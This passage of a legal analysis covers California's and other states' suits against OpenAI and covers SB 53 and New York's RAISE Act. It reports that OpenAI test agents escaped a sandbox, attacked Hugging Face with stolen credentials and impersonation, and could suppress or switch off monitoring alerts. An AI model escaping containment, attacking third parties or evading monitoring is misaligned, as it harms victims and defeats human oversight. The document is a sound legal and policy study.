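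A judge, not a jury, would decide the claim. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that defendants have no right to a jury under this law, even when the state seeks penalties. OpenAI therefore has less to fear from talk of rogue machines than it would in an ordinary injury case, where such talk could alarm a jury.

### The attack on Hugging Face

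In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of experimental models by running them as agents in a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to have no route to the outside world. According to the state's complaint, as described in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the agents escaped. Around 1,200 of them used a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, taking some 17,600 actions over two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

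Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the agents opened five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models and datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, its products or its services. The agents had also broken into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

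State officials responded quickly. On August 4, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened its own investigation in September.

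### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit arms, on November 16, 2026. Much of his case concerns what OpenAI had said about its experiments. He says the company assured the public that it ran them under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to stop a model from causing damage outside them.

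Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it was testing, though not from those it released. He says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

That may be the most damaging fact in the case, because OpenAI can hardly dispute it. One failure would not prove a claim of "robust" monitoring false, since good monitoring can miss things. But a company that claims constant oversight of an experiment would be expected to notice hundreds of agents attacking another business for more than two days.

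Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that, by the state's count, OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. The difference does not by itself establish deception, because California courts generally treat silence as fraudulent only if the company had a duty to disclose or if the omission made its statements misleading. OpenAI's position would be worse if it had presented the 27 incidents as a complete list. The count is also a poor measure of severity, because an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page and one that stole passwords could each count as one loss of control.

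According to *Vinyas's Shortform*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong (Vinyas, 2026), the state also argues under the fraudulent branch that the agents themselves acted deceptively when they impersonated people and used false credentials to enter other companies' systems. This theory is more novel than the one about OpenAI's assurances. California law makes it hard for a developer to blame its AI system for acting autonomously. But the fraudulent branch protects people from being misled, and it is not obvious that this covers a server accepting a stolen password.

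#### The nuisance claim and SB 53

In the public nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing puts anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk. The claim does not depend on anything the company said.

OpenAI could reply that the attack is over and that a court cannot order a company to clean up a risk. Bonta argues that similar attacks on other targets show a continuing danger. Courts in some states have resisted using nuisance law against modern industries. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought legislators should solve such problems. California's courts have been more receptive to nuisance claims, as in the case against lead paint companies.

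Bonta does not appear to rely on SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on ending public nuisances. Vinyas's list of the alleged violations does not include SB 53 either. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, so it would not have helped Bonta with the incidents that OpenAI did not disclose.

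The caption also omits an agreement that Bonta made with OpenAI in 2025, when he allowed the company to restructure. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, described the agreement as binding and said it required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. If OpenAI had skipped such a review, the state could enforce the agreement without showing that the public was likely to be misled.

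#### Relief and response

Bonta is seeking orders to end the practices he challenges and abate the nuisance, along with civil penalties, restitution and OpenAI's profits from any violations. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that Bonta describes its answers to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages.

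OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

These improvements could make a judge less likely to grant an injunction, since courts are reluctant to forbid conduct that has stopped and is unlikely to resume. Bonta has some evidence that the problem continues. He points out that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. He also alleges that the company's pause in training its most capable models lasted only from September 25 to October 1. A short pause could still be genuine if the company finished the necessary repairs in that time.

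### Florida and the eight-state suits

The Florida attorney general's office sued OpenAI on June 1, before the Hugging Face attack. Its complaint is about ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer product, and alleges deceptive practices and a public nuisance. According to the complaint, the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and got children addicted to it.

Florida also sued Sam Altman personally. It alleges that he chose which features went into ChatGPT and approved the deceptive conduct. Under Florida's statute, an executive can be liable if he took part in the deception, or if he knew about it and had the power to control it, but not merely because of his title. Altman's promotional statements make his liability easier to argue than that of an executive who never spoke in public.

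The state expressly said it was making no federal claim. This should make it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court, where judges might be more receptive to arguments that federal law overrides state law.

On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states coordinated their suits, used the same lawyers and included long identical passages, but filed separately. A judge in Idaho does not have to follow one in Iowa, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another on almost the same facts. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, as is Florida's, while California's is a Democrat. This suggests that the issue does not divide the parties in the usual way.

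The eight states accuse OpenAI of harming children and deceiving adults. According to Boone, they allege that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people and teenagers. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

The table lists OpenAI's alleged assurances alongside the facts the states use against them. The California entries are the state's paraphrases of what OpenAI said.

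| Suit | Safety claim | Fact alleged to contradict it | Main difficulty for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | OpenAI kept its experiments under "strict control" and "constant oversight" | It learned of the attack from the victim, days later | OpenAI's exact words may have been weaker than the paraphrase |
| California | Its sandboxes were "sufficiently fortified" to contain the models | Agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI lost control more than 80 times | The sandboxes may have looked adequate when OpenAI described them |
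| Florida | Safety is "core to our mission" | ChatGPT helped violent users and encouraged suicide | Courts usually treat such phrases as puffery |
| Florida | ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Children became addicted to it, without parental oversight | "Helps" does not promise success, and OpenAI offers parental controls |
| Florida | A "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about world events | The slogan is vague, and the study covered several chatbots |
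| Eight states | ChatGPT presents itself as agreeable and compassionate | It gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia | The chatbot's manner is not an explicit company claim |

Florida's evidence about errors is weaker than it looks. The 45 percent figure comes from a study by European and American broadcasters, who counted answers with any significant problem, including poor sourcing, so it does not mean that 45 percent of the answers stated something false. The study also used questions about the news, which are a poor test of whether ChatGPT can help a farmer keep records. The complaint is stronger where it identifies a specific fact that the advertisements omitted, such as that ChatGPT sometimes invents information.

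### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Texas had an easier claim to examine when it investigated Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI software summarized patients' records for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, meaning its software almost never made up something seriously wrong. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the software's safety.

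Pieces settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing, and it maintained that it had described its error rate accurately. No court ruled on the dispute. Under the settlement, if the company advertises such a measurement, it must explain what the measurement means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check its claims. It must also warn customers about known harmful uses of its products.

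An advertised error rate is easier to police than a claim that software is "safe," because investigators can calculate how likely their findings would be if the rate were true. Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 summaries and finds two severe hallucinations. If the true rate were the advertised 1 per 100,000, she would expect to find 0.1, and the chance of finding two or more would be about 1 in 200. This fairly small test would give her good reason to doubt the advertisement.

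The company, on the other hand, would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below the advertised 1 per 100,000. If it checked 10,000 and found none, it could say with the same confidence only that the rate was below about 3 per 10,000, which is 30 times the advertised limit. An investigator could ask how many summaries the company had checked before advertising the figure.

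The calculation still depends on what counts as "severe." If Pieces excluded an invented allergy because a doctor would probably notice it, the rate could be correct by the company's definition and still mislead a hospital. That is why Texas wanted the company to publish its definition and method.

A claim that OpenAI's sandboxes were secure is much harder for an investigator to check than a claim with a number, because "secure" doesn't specify how many escapes are allowed. A single large escape can still contradict the claim, but developers that want to avoid liability have an incentive to leave out numbers. An attorney general could respond by treating a vague safety claim as implying that the company had done a reasonable amount of testing, and then asking for the results.

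### Vagueness, timing and warnings

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. OpenAI defended itself by saying that some of the language in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, was ambiguous and that it had been trying to clarify it, Fortune (2026) reported. Ambiguity is a better defense against a claim that a company broke a rule than against a claim that it misled people, because a sentence that reasonable readers could take in two ways, one of them false, may still be likely to deceive many of them.

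In California, Bonta says the framework called for continuous, robust monitoring that OpenAI never put in place. OpenAI could argue that the passage described a goal. Bonta's case would be much stronger if the company had written elsewhere that it already monitored all its experiments.

The date of each statement also matters. If OpenAI described its sandboxes as secure in January and the first agent escaped in June, the description may have been true when OpenAI published it. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was misleading, but it must show that the statement was misleading when people read it. OpenAI would be more exposed if the description stayed online after its staff saw signs of an escape. This is why Bonta's allegation about the weeks before the attack is important. Internal messages would probably show who saw those signs and when.

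OpenAI may also cite its own warnings. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) quotes an August 2026 statement in which OpenAI wrote that without sufficient safeguards its models "can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems." That warning came too late to correct what people had read before July. Earlier warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks would not help much either, because they concerned the danger in general. A customer who reads that hacking models are dangerous and that OpenAI tests them in secure sandboxes may find the claim about sandboxes more reassuring because of the warning.

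The warning defense is stronger in the Florida case. ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, and a person who sees it every day would struggle to claim she thought the chatbot was infallible. Florida answers that the advertisements contained no such notice. A judge, like the FTC, would consider the overall impression an advertisement gives, and a later notice does not always correct a misleading one. A notice about mistakes also would not tell a parent that the chatbot might encourage a child to harm herself.

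Pusateri's point that every major AI lab faces the same challenge matters mainly to whether OpenAI's testing was unfair. If nobody knows how to contain such agents reliably, a judge may be slower to blame one company for failing. The point is a weak defense against the deception claim, because a company that cannot contain its agents does not have to claim otherwise.

### Section 230 and free speech

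Section 230 should matter little in California, because Bonta is suing over OpenAI's own statements and what its own agents did. It is more relevant to the other states' claims about ChatGPT's replies, although courts have not settled whether it covers those replies.

A ruling about Meta gives some guidance on how judges may separate claims about a product's design from claims about what the company told the public. Dozens of states had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children while telling the public that the platforms were safe. In October 2024, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over Musk's trial, held that Section 230 blocked parts of the states' claims about design features. She let most of their case go forward, including the claims that Meta had misled the public about the risks. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss and did not find that Meta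 had deceived anyone. Bernard and Hendrix reported that Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026, and that many of the eight states' claims against OpenAI resemble the states' earlier claims against Meta.

OpenAI may also invoke the First Amendment. Under *Kasky v. Nike*, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI aimed its statements about internal experiments at customers, which would be difficult for a technical paper written for other researchers. He would also have to show that the statements affected what customers thought they were buying. How OpenAI contains its agents might matter a great deal to a bank that gives them access to its computers, but probably not to someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes.

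xAI has tested a different free-speech argument against another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It claimed that the state was forcing it to speak and to reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj thought the case worth watching because other developers could use the same arguments against future transparency laws. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to The American Bazaar. The argument would be harder to make against Bonta's deception claim, since the Unfair Competition Law does not require OpenAI to describe its monitoring at all.

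No court has yet found that OpenAI deceived anyone in the California, Florida or eight-state cases.

### Counting violations

The penalty in California depends mostly on what a judge counts as a violation, which the statute does not define. The $2,500 maximum applies to each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued two defendants. In the following hypothetical example, all the numbers are assumed except the 80 losses of control. OpenAI is supposed to have published a misleading sentence about its monitoring, which stayed online for 200 days and which 400,000 Californians read.

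| What counts as one violation | Assumed number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each day the sentence was online | 200 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Each Californian who read it | 400,000 | $1 billion | $2 billion |

If the judge counted readers but set the penalty at $25 for each, the two defendants would owe $20 million in total. A judge must impose a penalty once the state proves a violation, but has wide discretion over the amount. Relevant factors include how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was willful, and how much money the defendant has. Florida's complaint values OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so a penalty of $400,000 would hardly deter it.

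California courts have counted violations in more than one way. In a case over misleading price comparisons by the online retailer Overstock, the trial judge counted violations by the day and imposed $6.8 million in penalties, which an appeals court upheld in 2017. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted each misleading brochure, set of instructions or other communication the company had distributed and imposed $1,250 for each, for a total of about $344 million.

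An appeals court reduced the penalty to $302 million in 2022 because the state had no evidence of what salespeople had told doctors in conversation. Bonta would need records showing how many people in California saw OpenAI's assurances, and OpenAI holds most of those records.

Johnson & Johnson also paid under California's False Advertising Law, which allows another $2,500 for each violation. The state relied on both laws in its complaint against the carmaker Hyundai. The caption of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI does not list the False Advertising Law, so unless he amends the complaint, he probably cannot collect a second penalty for the same statement.

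## Laws that require developers to follow their own safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Since January 2026, the state has been able to penalize a developer that breaks its framework, even if the developer deceived no one because it meant to follow the framework when it published it. The state does not have to show that anyone read the framework, relied on it or suffered harm.

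SB 53 is a compromise. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 draws on their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions, while giving officials ways to check the companies' claims.

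### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must publish a framework.

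The threshold measures computing power rather than ability, so a company that trained an equally dangerous model with less computing power could fall outside the law. From January 2027, a state agency must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions.

The framework needs to cover only catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition does not cover a chatbot encouraging one user to take an overdose, as Michael Lines alleges ChatGPT did.

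A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework every year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results, and the other steps it took to follow the framework.

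The duty to comply matters most, and how much it requires depends on the developer's wording. Suppose a developer commits in its framework that "an outside laboratory will test every frontier model for help with biological weapons before release." If it releases a model without this testing, it has violated SB 53, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If the developer instead writes that it "considers outside testing where appropriate", the state would have to show that the developer never considered outside testing.

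### False statements, good faith and penalties

SB 53 also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are further prohibited from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance. It applies outside advertising too, so it could cover an interview or a blog post, although a company would have a stronger First Amendment defense there.

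An exception covers a developer's statements if they were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A safety claim that an executive sincerely repeats without checking may therefore not qualify. The exception protects sincere, reasonable warnings that turn out to overstate the risk. It applies only to statements, so a developer that breaks its framework because it honestly misread its own rules cannot use it.

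The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework, and far less for the leading developers. The act does not define what counts as one violation.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53. The act does not mention an injunction to make a developer follow its framework, but the attorney general could probably seek one under the Unfair Competition Law, since breaking SB 53 would be an "unlawful" practice. It is less clear whether a customer who lost money could also seek one. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that bank customers could base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a federal statute that gave them no right to sue. SB 53 reserves its penalty for the attorney general, but it also preserves rights and remedies under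 other laws. Employees who work on the most serious risks can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a violation.

The act's rules on reporting accidents have a gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but most of the definition requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The one exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured no one when they attacked Hugging Face, and the law did not cover the attack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers this omission a mistake.

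OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A developer may have broken its framework, which must cover internal use, even if it had no duty to report the incident. If OpenAI's framework promised monitoring that the company never put in place, as Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his suit under other laws, SB 53 might give him a further claim.

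### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original act would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required annual independent audits. Legislators removed both provisions in amendments that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026.

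The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies most of SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the duty to comply, the ban on false statements and the good-faith exception. The table shows the main differences, based on the bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
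|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten topics |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to write further rules | No similar general power | Broad power for the Department of Financial Services |
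| Registration | None | Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee |
| Specific protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The words "in detail" could let a New York official argue that a framework promising "appropriate" safeguards is not detailed enough to comply with the law, whereas a California official would have less basis for that argument. The Department of Financial Services can also add reporting or publication requirements without new legislation. As in California, the duties add to those under other laws. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (Public.Law, 2026) preserves existing remedies, so a developer that follows its framework perfectly can still lose a negligence or deception case.

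New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and the financial services department has opened registration. Illinois has become the third state to enact such a law.

### Federal efforts to override the state laws

The Trump administration wants a single, lighter national standard. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order created a task force to sue states and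 proposed withholding some federal funds from those with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override such laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Cooley advised developers to keep complying with both acts until Congress or the courts intervene. In November, New York was still preparing for the RAISE Act to take effect.

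The administration has also become more worried about the risks. CSIS links the change to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after it had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House considered requiring a government review before developers release such models, but the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary one. A federal law that copied the state laws would preserve much of SB 53's effect. If it instead overrode them without requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks, those frameworks would become voluntary pledges again.

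SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a Department of Defense contract set a delivery date for a model that left no time for the tests in the developer's framework, the developer could argue that the contract excused it from those tests.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), The Midas Project, the campaign group that had criticized OpenAI's motion against Stuart Russell, alleged that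 this rating required safeguards OpenAI had not put in place. These were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI did not argue that it had installed those safeguards. It said the framework required them only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The quoted phrase is from the safety report OpenAI published with the model. The company conceded that the framework's own wording was "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it.

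Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This criticism is reasonable, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's interpretation is wrong. A company that waits to interpret its rule until it needs the exception will look as if it is changing the rule.

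OpenAI's reading also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which is hard to establish. The company acknowledged that it has no definitive test for this, so it used proxy tests and asked its internal experts to confirm the result. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In court, this uncertainty would probably help OpenAI, because the attorney general would have to prove the violation. If the framework had required the safeguards unless OpenAI could show that a model lacked autonomy, the same uncertainty would count against the company.

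If the state alleged that OpenAI had falsely claimed to comply, the company could invoke the good-faith exception and argue that its reading was reasonable. The exception would not apply if the state alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow the framework, and a judge would have to decide what the framework meant. A framework under SB 53 resembles both a contract and a law that imposes penalties. Judges often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, but they also tend to read penalty laws narrowly.

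The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including new ones on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The allegation has produced no ruling on what SB 53 requires when a framework is unclear.

### Developers can rewrite their own rules

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The developer chooses the thresholds, decides what safeguards are enough, and may change either. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

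SB 53 also does not specify which version of a framework applies during the 30 days a developer has to publish a change. A developer could weaken a rule on March 1, release a model on March 10 and publish the new rule on March 30. On March 10 the model would appear to violate the published framework, but the developer would answer that the rule had already changed. Since the act requires a developer to publish the framework it follows, a judge could reasonably hold the developer to the published version.

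OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. The new version allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had also dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models without listing this among the changes. SB 53 now requires OpenAI to publish and justify such a change if it is material.

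Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best known of these documents. In the original 2023 policy, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, it narrowed those rules so that they no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model's weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticized Anthropic for weakening the requirement days before the company had to meet it.

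Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version in February 2026 and gave up the general promise to pause. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. The company also argued that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was less clear than it had expected, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped. It committed instead to publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

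Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the change as evidence that methods for controlling risk were falling behind the models' abilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit, since a pause by one company might leave the most advanced models to less careful companies. But competition was already intense when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and the promise was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep.

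SB 53 probably did not prohibit the change. Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons, which is all the act requires when a developer revises its framework. In December 2025 the company had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore limit its enforceable framework to cautious commitments and put more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy. The act's ban on false statements still applies to both, because it covers everything the developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

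### Compliance before there was a penalty

The 2023 White House commitments show how companies behave when breaking a commitment carries no specific penalty. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories on indicators taken directly from the text of the commitments. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, for a total of 480 decisions, and supported each decision with a quotation.

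They agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording. A judge deciding whether to penalize a developer for breaking the same commitments would face the same difficulty.

OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safe development, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and so satisfied the commitment automatically. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

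The scoring was sometimes generous. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. The study also could not show that the commitments changed companies' behavior, because some would have tested their models anyway. It predates SB 53, so it provides a baseline for the law but no evidence of how well it works.

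Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role and require evidence that outsiders can check. SB 53 partly follows the last recommendation by requiring developers to report the steps they took under their frameworks, but it lets them decide how precise their commitments are.

### Whether enforcement makes companies quieter

A legal duty to follow their own frameworks gives developers a reason to commit to less. Suppose one developer publishes forty specific commitments and breaks one, while another publishes only general principles. The first could owe a $1 million penalty and the second nothing, even though the first may be much safer. The first developer's lawyers would then have good reason to replace "we will" with "we may" in the next version.

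SB 53 lists the topics a large developer must cover, so a developer cannot stay completely silent, but it can be vague, at least in California. Developers also have non-legal reasons to be specific. A hospital or bank choosing a model may insist on details, and vague language did not protect OpenAI from the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex or the publicity that followed.

There is little direct evidence about AI companies, but research on securities law supports the concern that legal liability discourages disclosure. A 2001 study by Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that technology firms issued more forecasts after Congress gave companies more legal protection for them in 1995. A 2009 study by Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies tended to disclose less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. Both studies concern information that companies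 could mostly choose to withhold, so the effect may be weaker where a law requires them to publish. The public also loses less when a company stops issuing earnings forecasts than when an AI developer stops describing how it tests whether its models could help make biological weapons.

Developers may sometimes be vague about their plans for honest reasons. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' safety practices, argues that companies should sometimes explain their plans for different situations but distinguish those plans from binding commitments. It also favors conditional commitments. A developer unsure whether a danger will arise can still promise what it will do if a particular warning sign appears. If a precaution would burden a company and achieve nothing unless others took it too, the company can promise to take it once its rivals give assurances that they will do the same,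 and explain how they could give those assurances. Anthropic's 2026 recommendations for the whole industry resemble this idea, but unlike a conditional promise, which takes effect when its condition is met, they do not bind anyone.

### Minimum standards, audits and protection for disclosure

The most direct remedy for vague frameworks is to have someone other than the developer set their minimum content. In May 2026, a bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) proposed that the financial services department adopt minimum standards by July 2028. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and the department would review them every year. A developer could then no longer comply with the law merely by following weak rules of its own. However, officials would have to decide how much risk is reasonable, which experts disagree about.

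*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is persuasive for technical thresholds, which may be out of date within a year. It is less persuasive for basic requirements that do not depend on the technology, such as requiring developers to state what triggers each safeguard, or to publish any weakening of a rule before it takes effect. Ziosi treats the amount of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53.

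Another weakness is that outsiders usually cannot see whether a company did what it promised. Independent audits would address this. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, but according to CSIS, Illinois kept one in its law. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests in its framework, but cannot object that the tests were too easy unless the law sets minimum standards.

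Officials also need enough expertise to use their powers. In late 2025, Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). Such staff could examine, for instance, whether OpenAI's proxy tests for autonomy were a reasonable basis for withholding the disputed safeguards.

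Legislators could also discourage developers from withholding information by protecting those that disclose their own failures. SB 53 partly does this by keeping incident reports out of public records, but it does not guarantee a smaller penalty for a developer that discovers it has broken its framework and promptly admits it. In aviation, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalize a pilot for an accidental violation reported within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI would make it safer for a developer to admit that it had accidentally missed a required test, but would leave it fully liable if it had skipped the test on purpose.

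## Safety statements made to investors

Since the 1930s, Congress has required companies that sell shares to the public to disclose bad news, and investors can sue a company that leaves it out. These rules protect people from buying shares on false information. They don't require a company to be safe, so a developer that describes a dangerous practice fully and accurately has complied.

### Two ways for an investor to sue

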